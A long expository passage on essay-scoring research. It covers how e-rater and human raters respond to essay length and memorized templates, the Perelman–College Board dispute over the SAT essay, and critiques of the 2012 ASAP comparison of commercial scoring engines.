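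Templates like this suit a program that measures the features described earlier. They supply an introduction, a conclusion and plenty of connecting phrases, and they dilute the student's own mistakes. Because e-rater divides errors by words, adding 225 correct memorized words to 150 of the student's own would cut every error rate by 60%. (The template that Samant and colleagues found has a few grammatical errors of its own, so the real benefit would be a little smaller.)

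In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (2013), ETS researchers Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues used a program to detect shell language in more than 200,000 real GRE issue and argument essays. They checked its results against the judgments of two scoring experts and concluded that it worked well. They then used it to choose essays for rescoring, to find out whether shell language had affected the original scores.

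Bejar and colleagues found no evidence that shell language had raised the original scores. The new scores were lower, but they attribute this to leniency in the original scoring rather than to shell language. Since GRE scores rest on the judgments of human raters, the result is mildly reassuring about those raters but doesn't tell us how e-rater alone would have scored the same essays. And if the people who rescored the essays were just as impressed by shell language as the original raters, comparing the two sets of scores would not reveal its effect.

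That possibility is realistic, because memorized text is hard to recognize in a single essay. Samant and colleagues, who worked on the Pearson Test of English, say that raters often give a test-taker the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and realize where the text came from only after reading nearly the same sentences several times. When two raters judged whether each of 4,000 responses contained templated text, they agreed on 77%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect.

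### Differences between groups of test-takers

Comparisons of e-rater with human raters across countries provide indirect evidence about memorized text. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali published one in 2012 and summarize it in Wendler and Bridgeman. They sampled about 3,000 GRE essays on issue prompts and another 3,000 on argument prompts. For most groups, e-rater's average scores were close to the human raters'. On the issue prompts, e-rater predicted a human rater's score better than a second human rater did for every gender and ethnic group they examined.

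Mainland China was the exception, with essays on the issue prompts averaging 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The gap was much smaller in other Asian countries, including Taiwan, where test-takers speak the same language as in mainland China, so Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali think the cause is cultural rather than linguistic. They suggest that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorize large chunks of generic, correct text, which human raters mark down as off-topic but e-rater does not. The gap was also smaller on argument prompts, and they argue that generic text is harder to fit into those essays.

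This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how much memorized text the essays contained. The explanation also does not account for every difference between groups. On the argument prompts, African American test-takers scored lower with e-rater than with human raters, averaging about 3.1 and 3.3 respectively.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistics and human review to investigate the causes. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a blog post by a test-preparation tutor, quotes what the reviewing raters found. Shell text and text copied from the prompt were common in essays from China, "particularly for argument", and produced three-paragraph essays with few ideas and poor language. This supports the idea that memorized text matters, but it complicates the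 2012 account, because if filler was more common in argument essays, its frequency can't explain why the gap was smaller there. Copying from the prompt may be part of the explanation, since an argument prompt gives the student a whole argument to copy.

Ramineni and Williamson also found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. This matters for padding because a weighted sum lets a student make up for missing ideas with more of something else. If a hypothetical program gives 20% of the weight to content, 50% to organization and development, and 30% to language, an essay that rates 1, 6 and 5 on these gets 0.2 + 3.0 + 1.5, or 4.7. A human rater may instead apply the rule that an essay without an argument gets at most a 2, however good its organization and language.

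According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the 2018 study found that e-rater overvalued organization and development, was more lenient than human raters on language errors and sometimes undervalued content. They also cite Enright and Quinlan (2010), who found that e-rater's organization and development scores were highly correlated with essay length, and that length accounted for about 60% of the variance in its overall scores. A program that overvalues these two features will therefore tend to overvalue long essays. Neither finding shows how much of the gap for Chinese test-takers comes from length, because filler also changes an essay's vocabulary and error rate.

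### Measuring the payoff from padding by simulation

To find out what a trick is worth, researchers can apply it to responses that already have a score. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, used simulation to quantify how susceptible scoring systems are to gaming. An ETS patent by the same two researchers and others, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, gives the method in detail. A program alters each of *N* responses in the same way, and the scoring engine scores both versions. The average gain is

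$$\text{lift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{score}(T(R_i)) - \text{score}(R_i)\right]$$

where *R*<sub>i</sub> is the original response and *T*(*R*<sub>i</sub>) is the altered one. This is the comparison that the 2001 study lacked, since everything except the alteration stays the same.

Higgins and colleagues tried the method on three scoring engines, which they identify only by letters, using responses to ten prompts. They repeated each response up to two extra times, inserted as many as 30 words from the prompt and as many as 30 academic words, and tested every combination of these changes. Two extra copies raised scores from the most vulnerable engine by an average of 0.18 points; the other two were less susceptible. Random words from the prompt raised scores somewhat on all three.

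The combinations raised scores far more. On four of the ten prompts, the best one raised the most vulnerable engine's scores by more than a point on average. Tripling the length alone had added only 0.18 points, so much of the larger gain probably came from the added vocabulary, which took far fewer words. These results are for the best of 53 possible alterations on each prompt. A student would have to choose one without knowing which would work, and would probably gain less.

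### The human rater as a safeguard

NCTE objects that such tricks separate students by whether they know how to fool a machine rather than by how well they write. ETS replies that students would also have to fool a human rater. In a 2005 paper that Wendler and Bridgeman summarize, Monaghan and Bridgeman agree that clever nonsense can fool the software but point out that the criticism assumes there is no human rater.

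How well a human rater guards against padding depends on how the test combines the human and e-rater scores. Take a padded essay that a human rater scores 3 and e-rater scores 5. If the test averages them, the student gets a 4, which keeps half of the inflation. The GRE uses e-rater only to check the human score, and a gap of more than half a point brings in a second human rater. If that rater also gives a 3, the student gets a 3 and gains nothing from the padding.

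ETS chose this arrangement partly because of the results for China, which were as large as 0.60 standard deviations on issue prompts in the evaluation before 2008. It was more cautious than fully replacing one of the raters with e-rater, and it still saved money. ETS expected about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score, compared with all of them under the old system. Ramineni and Williamson conclude that the arrangement prevented the differences between groups from harming test-takers' scores.

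Comparing e-rater's score with a human rater's catches padding only if the padding raises e-rater's score more than the human's. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, but both give it a 4 because it is long. Since the scores agree, nobody reads the essay again and the 4 stands. Human scores also rise with essay length, so e-rater is poorly suited to catching a rater who has overvalued a long essay.

Bridgeman tested several arrangements on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. He used their scores from one sitting to predict their score from the other, which was based on at least four human ratings.

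| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point of the score from the other occasion |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 72.9% |
| One human rater, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two human raters | 76.6% |
| One human rater combined with e-rater | 77.7% |

Combining e-rater's score with the human score worked best, by a small margin, even though it removes the protection against padding. The test can't show which arrangement is fairer, because a student who has memorized a template can use it on both occasions, and any credit the human raters give for it will then look like a stable ability.

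Besides the human rater and the flags, ETS developed software for the GRE that finds text very similar to another test-taker's. The last column below follows from how each safeguard works.

| Kind of padding | Safeguard aimed at it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated paragraphs | Repetition flag | The same point in different words |
| Extreme length | Length flag | An essay padded from 300 to 500 words |
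| Text copied from the prompt | Flag for repeating the prompt | A paraphrase of the prompt |
| A memorized essay on another topic | Off-topic flag | Generic text with topic words in the gaps |
| Filler that many people have memorized | Similarity software | A new template, or one that few people use |
| Wordiness in the student's own prose | Human rater only | Whatever the human rater doesn't mark down |

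Safeguards against memorized text also become less effective over time. Samant and colleagues built a detector for the Pearson test that compares each response with a list of known templates and with the prompt, then counts the words that match neither. This count is in effect the length of the response without the borrowed text. On 106 test responses, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that human experts had labeled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the others. Some of the responses it missed used templates not on its list.

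After Pearson put the detector into use, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily because test-takers switched to new templates. Online forums warned that "the algorithm had changed". Each update to the detector brought the detection rate back up until the templates changed again. More online videos now tell test-takers that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they need to address the question and fill the gaps with more than single words.

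## The dispute over the SAT essay and human graders, 2005 to 2012

The dispute over the SAT essay concerned scores given by people rather than software. It began in March 2005, as the College Board, which runs the SAT, was introducing the essay. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, attended a conference panel on the new test and got the impression that longer essays scored higher whatever the student wrote. A College Board representative told him he was jumping to conclusions. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports that Perelman went to his hotel room, counted the words in the panel's sample essays and entered the numbers in a spreadsheet.

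Over the next few weeks Perelman did the same with every graded sample the College Board had made public. There were 54: 15 in a booklet for high schools, 23 on the College Board's website and 16 that it used to train raters. The shortest essays, typically 100 words, had the lowest score of 1, and the longest, about 400 words, had the top score of 6. He told Winerip that if you graded them by length without reading them, "you'd be right over 90 percent of the time". When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman correctly guessed that it was a 4. Salon's *Testing, testing* reports that he correctly guessed the scores of all ten sample essays he was shown this way.

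He advised students to write as much as possible and to include lots of facts, "even if they're made up". He based the advice about facts on the College Board's own guide, which instructed raters not to penalize factual errors. One sample essay with a perfect 6 dated the firing on Fort Sumter, which began the American Civil War, to late 1862 instead of early 1861. A high school junior told Salon that she and her friends had heard about the finding about length on their way to the May test, "so we all tried to write as much as possible".

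College Board officials told Winerip that length and score were correlated, but not as strongly as Perelman said. They said that raters also rewarded good short essays, and that the College Board had made a mistake by not releasing any.

### What "over 90 percent" could mean

The press reports don't explain how Perelman arrived at the figure, and it could mean at least three things. He may have meant that length predicted the exact score of at least 49 of the 54 essays, which is the literal reading. If the samples were spread evenly over the six scores, that would require a correlation of about 0.98. He may instead have meant that length accounted for over 90% of the variance, which requires a correlation of at least 0.95. Or he may have counted a prediction as right if it came within a point of the actual score, which is a much easier standard to meet.

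Whichever he meant, sample essays are a poor guide to how raters score real ones. A set of samples has to illustrate every score, so it contains far more 1s and 6s than a normal batch of essays. This alone raises the correlation. If the average length rises steadily with the score, and lengths vary equally around that average at every score, the correlation in the samples is

$$r_{\text{samples}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

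where *r* is the correlation among all essays and *u* is the standard deviation of the scores in the samples divided by the standard deviation among all essays. On the six-point scale, real SAT scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85. Samples spread evenly from 1 to 6 would have one of 1.71, so *u* is about 2. The correlation of 0.62 that Kobrin and colleagues found on real essays then becomes almost 0.85, and the shared variance rises from 39% to about 71%, although the raters have not changed at all.

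The choice of essays within each score probably raised the correlation further. Good training samples are clear examples of their score, so the people who pick them have reason to avoid essays on which raters disagree. A brilliant 200-word essay, for example, is a confusing example of a 6. The College Board had released no good short essays, so the samples lacked the cases that would have weakened the correlation. Perelman's ten correct guesses have the same problem, because those were sample essays too.

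The samples still matter because raters learned from them. If all the 6s in a training set are long and all the 1s are short, raters could pick up a preference for length that is not in the rubric. They also had little time to look past length, since the College Board told them to read each essay once, in two or three minutes. Perelman's analysis is therefore better evidence of what the College Board showed its raters than of the scores they later gave.

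### The College Board's study of real essays

Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, who worked for the College Board, responded with a study of 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the new test, in March, May and June 2005. They used six prompts, one from the East Coast and one from the West Coast for each date, and sampled students to represent the main ethnic and language groups. Students wrote the essays by hand, so temporary staff counted the words. A second person recounted about a tenth of the essays, and the two counts were within two words of each other for 77% of these and within 50 words for 94%.

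The essays averaged 290 words, with a standard deviation of about 82, and the average total score from the two raters was 7.1 out of 12. The overall correlation between word count and score was 0.62, and Kobrin and colleagues found correlations from 0.57 to 0.68 for individual prompts. The correlation also varied a little between groups of students, from 0.59 for Black and Hispanic students to 0.65 for Asian students and for boys, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

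In practical terms, an essay 100 words longer than another scored about 1.3 points higher on average on the 12-point scale. That is a large difference, but it still leaves a lot of room for error in predicting any one essay's score. The study's figures make it possible to estimate how often a length-only rule would have been right on these essays, if its errors follow a normal curve:

| Scoring rule | Exact total score | Within 1 point of 12 | Within 2 points of 12 |
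|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the score from the word count | 29% | 73% | 93% |
| Give every essay a 7 | 23% | 61% | 85% |

Two points on the 12-point scale equal one point on the six-point scale that each rater used. So Perelman's claim roughly holds for real essays if "right" means within a point on the six-point scale, but it is far off if "right" means the exact score. Under the looser standard, giving every essay the same score does nearly as well as scoring by length.

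The study also looked at three other features, including whether an essay reached the second page of the answer booklet, which some students believed would help. The 84% who reached it averaged 7.4, while the rest averaged 5.3. Most of this gap comes from word count. After adjusting for it, Kobrin and colleagues put the averages at 7.2 and 6.5.

The remaining 0.7 points might mean that raters gave credit for essays that looked long, since large handwriting fills more space with the same words. But the difference could also come from an imperfect adjustment for word count. If some word counts were wrong, whether an essay reached the second page would still help indicate its true length. And if the first couple of hundred words affect the score more than later ones, a straight-line adjustment would not fully remove the effect of length for the shortest essays.

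| Feature added to the prediction | Variance in scores explained so far |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 39.0% |
| Reached the second page | 40.6% |
| Written in the first person | 41.7% |
| Number of paragraphs | 41.8% |

Five-paragraph essays had the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 5.6 for single-paragraph essays. Critics had accused the test of encouraging the five-paragraph formula. However, the number of paragraphs added almost nothing to the prediction of scores, largely because longer essays have more paragraphs. Kobrin and colleagues also did not check whether the five-paragraph essays followed the formula.

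They concluded that length is related to scores, but much less closely than Perelman had claimed, and that students need to write a certain amount to develop a point of view. They cited a 220-word essay that scored 11, when its length alone would have predicted about 6, and a 329-word essay that scored a perfect 12. These examples show that raters could recognize a good short essay, but not how reliably they did so.

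Length accounts for 39% of the variance in scores, but for a larger share of the variance on which raters agree. If, for example, three quarters of the variance were consistent from one pair of raters to another, length would account for 39/75 of that part, or just over half.

The correlations between essay length and score for all six SAT prompts lie within the range of 0.50 to 0.70 that was usual in the studies Powers reviewed in 2005. The College Board could fairly say that Perelman's samples had exaggerated the problem. But similarity to other timed essay tests is a weak defense against a critic who thinks such tests in general reward length.

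### Beckman's survey and the Ohio teachers

In 2010, Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old at Stuyvesant High School in New York, revived the argument. He had taken the SAT twice and got a higher essay score the second time, for an essay he considered worse. The second essay was longer, and he later discovered that it contained a factual error. According to The Harvard Crimson, he made this the subject of a project for his statistics class, collecting the essay lengths and scores of about 115 friends.

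Good Morning America's *Has Teen Unlocked the Secret to a Better SAT Score?* (2010) reports that longer essays almost always scored higher in a teenager's survey, and that he put the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance at 10<sup>−18</sup>. This probability is evidence of a relationship, but it depends on the number of essays as well as the strength of the relationship. With 115 essays, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which is at the top of the usual range and means that length accounted for roughly half the variance in scores. The survey therefore did not reproduce Perelman's 90%, although Perelman said that it confirmed his research.

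The data were limited because the students all came from one school, reported their own scores and counted lines instead of words, so large handwriting counted as extra length. Friends who had an interesting score or liked Beckman's theory may also have been more willing to answer.

To account for the possibility that better students simply write more, Beckman compared the two essays of students who had taken the test twice. Every one of them had scored at least as well on the longer essay. This comparison is better because it holds the student constant, but the two essays may still differ in quality as well as length. The same student may have more to say about one prompt, or may have practiced between the two tests, and then write an essay that is both longer and better. The College Board made a similar point in its reply, saying that longer essays often convey nuanced and persuasive arguments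 more effectively.

English teachers in Ohio also tested Perelman's claim, in an exercise they presented in 2012. They had 42 high school juniors write an essay in 25 minutes, and 20 high school and college teachers each scored all 42 papers out of 40. Papers of 51 to 159 words averaged 15 points. The next three groups, in order of length, averaged 21, 24 and 26, and the longest paper had 477 words. An extra hundred words or so thus went with a gain of six points among the shortest papers but only two among the longest.

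Word count correlated with scores at 0.60 for high school teachers who had trained with the rubric and 0.71 for those who had not. For college teachers, the correlations were 0.62 with training and 0.64 without. Training may have weakened the connection with length, but with only 42 papers these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Does more time make length matter less?

Perelman came to blame the problem on the short, timed essay itself. He argued that nobody outside testing has to write quickly about a general question they have never considered. In the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT*, he proposed replacing the 25-minute essay with two substantial ones written over a day.

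Perelman developed the argument in a later chapter on automated scoring, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. In the early twentieth century, the College Board gave applicants an hour, a choice of questions and a suggested length of about 350 words, and readers often disagreed on scores. After the Second World War, testers improved agreement by giving everyone the same question, using a rubric and shortening the time allowed. Perelman contends that much of this agreement is about length. Raters who disagree about the quality of an argument can still see that one essay is twice as long as another.

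To support this, he compared the variance that length and holistic scores share under different time limits. The shared variance was 40% to 60% when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours.

The difference in writing time may explain such a decline. In 25 minutes, a student who thinks and writes quickly can produce far more than one who doesn't, and whatever makes a student fluent may also improve the essay. Over three days, everyone has time to write as much as they want, so length is a weaker sign of fluency.

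But Perelman took his figures from separate sources instead of giving comparable students different amounts of time. He used three College Board research reports (one of them the study by Kobrin and colleagues), Beckman's survey, and data from online and timed writing tests he gave at MIT. The essays with longer deadlines presumably came mostly from MIT, since the SAT allowed only 25 minutes. If so, they differ from the SAT essays in more than time. MIT students are highly selected, so their scores may vary less, which tends to lower correlations. The questions, raters and instructions about length may also have differed.

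Exams in other subjects provide a rough check. Cambridge Assessment's *How much do I need to write to get top marks* (2018) covers an A-level English literature exam, which British students take at about 18 and which gives them two hours to write two essays. Word counts from 5,010 handwritten scripts correlated with marks at 0.47. For a 45-minute essay at GCSE, which students take at about 16, the correlation was 0.46. In both cases, length accounts for a little over 20% of the variance in marks, close to Perelman's figure for a one-hour essay.

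A law exam fits less well. Students had four hours and could use their books and notes, yet the correlation between length and grade that *Correlation Between Grades and Essay Answer Length* reports was 0.60, or 36% of the variance. (The grade also included 13 multiple-choice questions, which counted for a third.)

| Task | Time | Variance shared with length |
|---|---|---|
| Short essays in Perelman's comparison | 25 minutes | 40–60% |
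| GCSE literature essay | 45 minutes | 21% |
| A-level literature essays | About 1 hour each | 22% |
| One-hour essays in Perelman's comparison | 1 hour | About 20% |
| Law exam | 4 hours | 36% |
| Take-home essays in Perelman's comparison | 72 hours | 10% or less |

The number of minutes is therefore only part of the explanation, and whether students run out of time may matter more. The median answer on the law exam was about 3,750 words, or 16 words a minute for four hours, compared with 12 words a minute for the average SAT essay. Even four hours can be a tight limit when students have that much to write.

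Perelman says that length seems to have much less influence when students write about something they know. The literature exams are consistent with this, because students had studied for them, but the law students had also studied for their exam.

In the British exams, longer essays tended to get higher marks, but only up to a point. Cambridge Assessment (2018) found that marks for the GCSE essay levelled off beyond 700 words. Nearly all essays under 200 words failed, but some under 500 got top marks. At A level, marks levelled off at around 1,300 words per essay. One A-level candidate filled an 11-page answer booklet and four extension booklets and got an E, the lowest passing grade.

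The smallest figure Perelman cites comes from Norton's 1990 study of essays that students wrote in their own time for a first-year psychology course. Length and grade shared only 1.7% of their variance, a correlation of 0.13. The essays had a limit of 1,250 words, which makes lengths more alike, so the low correlation doesn't show that length stops mattering once students have plenty of time.

The formula used for the sample essays also applies here, with *u* now comparing the spread of lengths instead of scores. Suppose a word limit had reduced the standard deviation of SAT essay lengths from 82 words to 20, and raters had responded to each extra word exactly as before. Then *u* is about 0.25, the correlation falls from 0.62 to 0.19, and the shared variance drops below 4%. Norton's result could therefore mean that tutors ignored length, but a word limit could produce a similar figure even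 if they rewarded it.

Word limits can reduce the actual influence of length on scores, because a rater's preference for length can't do much to separate students who all write about the same amount. A testing program could therefore use a limit without first settling whether raters are biased. Perelman notes that most academic and professional writing comes with an expected length, and that the timed essay is unusual in having none.

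### The end of the SAT essay

The 25-minute essay carried little weight in admissions. It made up a quarter of the SAT writing score, and multiple-choice questions made up the rest. In 2005, only 429 of about 1,600 four-year colleges had told the College Board that they would require writing scores. The College Board announced in 2014 that it would make the essay optional, according to KGOU (2024).

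In January 2021 the College Board announced that it would drop the optional essay as well. In *An Update on Reducing and Simplifying Demands on Students*, it said that students have other ways to show they can write essays and that the pandemic had sped up existing plans to simplify testing. It did not mention length or how raters had scored the essays. Few colleges still required the scores by then. Jeremiah Quinlan, Yale's dean of undergraduate admissions, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that the essay had been of limited value.

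After June 2021 the essay was offered only in states that used it in their own school testing, including Delaware and Oklahoma. The College Board's *SAT School Day Student Guide* (2025) still lists it for some states, with a time limit of 50 minutes instead of 25. Michigan stopped requiring it on July 1, 2026. In *As scores dip, Michigan law takes effect dropping essay from standardized test* (James, 2026), Matt Koleszar, one of the state legislators behind the change, said that the test does nothing to assess the kind of writing colleges want and that colleges "don't even look at the score".

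## The 2012 comparison of commercial scoring systems, and how much of it was word count

In 2012, most American states were planning new school exams with written sections. Two groups of states hoped that software would make these sections faster and cheaper to score. That year, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a well-publicized trial of commercial essay-scoring software. As part of it, Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, compared nine scoring engines with human raters.

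The engines' developers included ETS, Pearson, CTB/McGraw-Hill, Vantage Learning and Carnegie Mellon University, according to Education Week (2012). Six states supplied 22,029 human-scored essays by students in grades 7 to 10, in eight sets with one prompt each. About 60% of the essays were for training the engines, and the results come from 4,343 of the others, with 304 to 601 per set.

Shermis and Hamner used five measures: exact agreement, agreement within one point, kappa (exact agreement corrected for chance), QWK and correlation. They concluded that automated scoring could produce "scores similar to human scores". The University of Akron went further in its press release, announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy" and saying the software was sometimes more reliable than human scorers.

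ASAP also held a public competition, which is easy to confuse with this study. Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning* reports that 140 contestants competed to agree as closely as possible with expert graders, with $100,000 for the top three. Shermis and Hamner's paper covers only the private comparison of the nine engines. But researchers went on using the roughly 13,000 training essays, which were available online with their scores, as the standard dataset for testing new scoring programs. (By 2025 these essays were close to saturated as a benchmark, according to *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025), which uses a later and different collection, ASAP 2.0.)

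### The results set by set

Perelman, who had counted the words in the SAT samples, wrote the fullest critique. He presented it at a conference of writing teachers in March 2013, and it appears in a later collection as Perelman (2024), *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*. The table below uses his summary of the QWK results. Set 2 has two rows because its essays received one score for content and style and another for correct language.

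| Set | Task | Score the engines had to match | Two human raters | Median engine | Range of engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter about the effects of computers | Sum of two ratings | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2A | Essay on library censorship: content and style | First rater's score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2B | The same essay: correct language | First rater's score | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
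| 3 | How the setting affects a cyclist | Higher of two ratings | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 4 | Why a story ends as it does | Higher of two ratings | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5 | The mood of a text | Higher of two ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6 | Problems with docking airships | Higher of two ratings | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
| 7 | Story about patience | Sum of two ratings | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
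| 8 | Story about laughter | Mostly the sum of two ratings | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

Averaged over the nine rows, the median engine's QWK is 0.74 and the human raters' is 0.75, so the headline looks fair on this measure, but not on exact agreement. In six of the nine rows, two human raters gave the same score more often than the best engine matched its target, and in a seventh they tied with it. On set 7, the raters agreed exactly on 28% of the essays, while the median engine matched its target on 12%. The engine's QWK was still higher than the raters' because set 7 has a long scale, on which a miss of a point or two lowers QWK very little.

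### Paragraphs about a text

Perelman's first objection is that most of these texts were too short to be essays. In sets 3 to 7, the average length ranged from 99 to 173 words, about one paragraph. The engines received the longer essays without paragraph breaks, so they could not use paragraphing to judge how well a student had organized the argument.

The rubrics for sets 3 to 6 also rewarded understanding of a text, not writing. For set 6, students read about the plan to moor airships to the Empire State Building and described the obstacles. The scoring notes listed the obstacles, such as flammable gases, violent winds and laws against low-flying airships. Perelman, whose only programming class was in 1967, thought he could write a program that scored these answers very well by counting key words and their synonyms.

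Jaison Morgan, one of the project's managers, told Perelman that his team had spent three months asking every state for longer pieces. He admitted that some were shorter than the team had wanted but said the states classified them as essays. That is a reasonable defense of the choice of material, since states would have used the software on such answers, but it doesn't support a general claim about grading essays, particularly since sets 5 and 6, where the engines did well against the raters, came from reading tests.

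### The resolved score

Perelman's main statistical objection is that Shermis and Hamner used different benchmarks for human raters and engines. They measured human reliability by comparing one rater with the other, but they compared each engine with the "resolved score", the essay's single official score. In sets 3 to 6, which contain 55% of the essays, the resolved score was the higher of the two ratings.

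That rule helps an engine. Suppose four essays are all on the border between a 3 and a 4, so each rater is equally likely to give either score. The engine can't distinguish the essays and gives them all a 4.

| Essay | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Resolved score | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The raters agree on two of the four essays. The engine's scores also match each rater's on two, but they match the resolved score on three. An engine trained on resolved scores will learn to round up like this, whereas the human raters didn't know that only the higher score would count.

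The averages in the real data fit this account. On set 5, the two raters averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the resolved score averaged 2.51, and the engines averaged between 2.44 and 2.54. In all four sets, the two raters' combined average was 0.12 to 0.18 points below the average resolved score.

Taking the higher rating can't explain why the median engine also beat the raters on sets 1, 7 and 8, where the resolved score was usually a sum. But a sum is an easier target too, because the two raters' random errors partly cancel out. If two equally good raters correlate with each other at *r*, a third rater of the same quality would correlate with their sum at

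$$r_{\text{third, sum}} = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

On sets 1, 7 and 8, the raters' scores correlated at 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61. A third human rater would have correlated with the resolved score at about 0.78, 0.78 and 0.68 by this formula. The median engine reached 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, so its apparent lead over human raters shrinks to about 0.02 or less.

Set 2 allows a fairer comparison because its resolved score was the first rater's score alone. The second rater agreed with that score better than any engine did, on both content and language, by both QWK and exact agreement. This is the study's best evidence that human raters were still ahead of the engines, although it comes from a single prompt.

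### The replies

Perelman also objected that the paper contained no tests of statistical significance. Nine engines, nine rows and five measures give 405 results, and some will look impressive by luck. This is a good reason to distrust the best engine's result on any one set, but luck affects the medians less.

Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that Perelman's criticisms mostly didn't add up. "We're at least doing some research," he said, and "our critics seem to be a little bit short on that". He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, but said that agreeing not to was one of the conditions for testing the vendors' software. He said others could analyze the results further.

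Shermis disputed the importance of the resolved-score problem in 2014, according to *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017), a report on a plan to use automated scoring for Australia's national school tests. That same year, Shermis published a peer-reviewed version of the study, which ended with a fairly long list of its limitations. Perelman also cites a reanalysis by Bennett and Zhang (2016), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, which found that the human raters had been more reliable than the engines. Bennett held a research chair at ETS, one of the nine developers, so he had no obvious motive to criticize the software.

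A Pearson vice president refused a reporter's request to let Perelman try the company's scoring engine, saying, "He wants to show why it doesn't work."

### Word count and the human scores

In 2014 Perelman published a second critique, *When "the State of the Art" Is Counting Words*. According to the summary by Jeon and Strube (2021) in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, he argues that scoring programs rely on essay length and get their top results on the ASAP essays because length correlates highly with score. In his 2017 report, Perelman calls length the strongest single proxy in most scoring engines.

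Jeon and Strube checked this claim for human scores. Across the eight ASAP sets, essay length and human score had an average correlation of 0.702, so they shared about half their variance. The relationship was strong in every set except the eighth. In a collection of TOEFL essays, the average correlation was 0.591, which corresponds to about 35% shared variance.

Perelman blames the weaker correlation in set 8 on its wide range of scores, which he says adds statistical noise. A wide scale doesn't lower a correlation by itself, but disagreement between raters does, and they agreed less on this set than on any other. The essays were also by far the longest, averaging 770 words and punctuation marks combined. If scores level off once an essay is long enough, as Cambridge Assessment found in British exams, length will predict scores less well in this set.

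On the short-answer sets, part of the correlation between length and score is probably legitimate. The rubric for set 6, for example, rewards naming more of the obstacles, which takes more words. The correlation is harder to justify this way on sets 1 and 7. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) found that in both sets, longer essays with more connecting words tended to get higher human grades regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes. Yet the set 7 rubric required raters to score language conventions as one of four traits.

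### What happened when a program could see length

Jeon and Strube also tested how much a scoring program gains from length. They used a small neural network that reads an essay word by word and produces a list of numbers, *h*, at each word. Earlier systems commonly averaged these lists over the *n* words of the essay, which removes most of the direct information about length. Jeon and Strube divided the sum by *L*, the average length of all the essays in the set:

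$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t = \frac{n}{L}\times\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right)$$

The result is the ordinary average multiplied by *n*/*L*, so the numbers for an essay of twice the usual length come out twice as large. Nothing else about the network changed. These are its QWK results with human scores:

| Set | Ordinary average | With length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.696 |
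| 3 | 0.680 | 0.687 |
| 4 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| 6 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| 7 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| 8 | 0.536 | 0.706 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.766 |

With essay length added, the simple network performed as well as much more elaborate neural systems, two of which averaged 0.764. Adding length made no difference on the TOEFL essays. Jeon and Strube take this as evidence that the earlier systems' good results on ASAP might depend on the high correlation between length and score in that dataset.

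The results for individual sets fit that explanation less well. About 70% of the total gain comes from set 8, where length predicts human scores least well. Perhaps averaging over so many words blurs the differences between essays, leaving the network little besides length to use. When Jeon and Strube replaced the small network with XLNet, a large language model already trained on other text, adding length barely changed the score (0.766 without it and 0.767 with it). XLNet may have inferred length by itself or extracted enough other evidence from the essays.

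Other work also suggests that agreement on this kind of task is easy to reach. Boulanger describes a scoring system with only five baseline writing features that compares very well with state-of-the-art systems. In the 2012 study, MetaMetrics entered an engine that measured general text complexity and was not trained on the individual prompts. It was the weakest of the nine overall, but on set 8 its QWK was 0.63, slightly above the 0.61 between the two human raters.

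### What a length-only baseline would have added

The correlation of 0.702 gives a rough idea of how well a word counter would have done in Shermis and Hamner's comparison. Suppose a program turns word counts into scores with the same average and the same standard deviation, σ, as the human scores. If length and human score correlate at *r*, the average squared difference between the two sets of scores is 2σ²(1 − *r*). Matching the scores at random would give 2σ². So

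$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{2\sigma^2} = r$$

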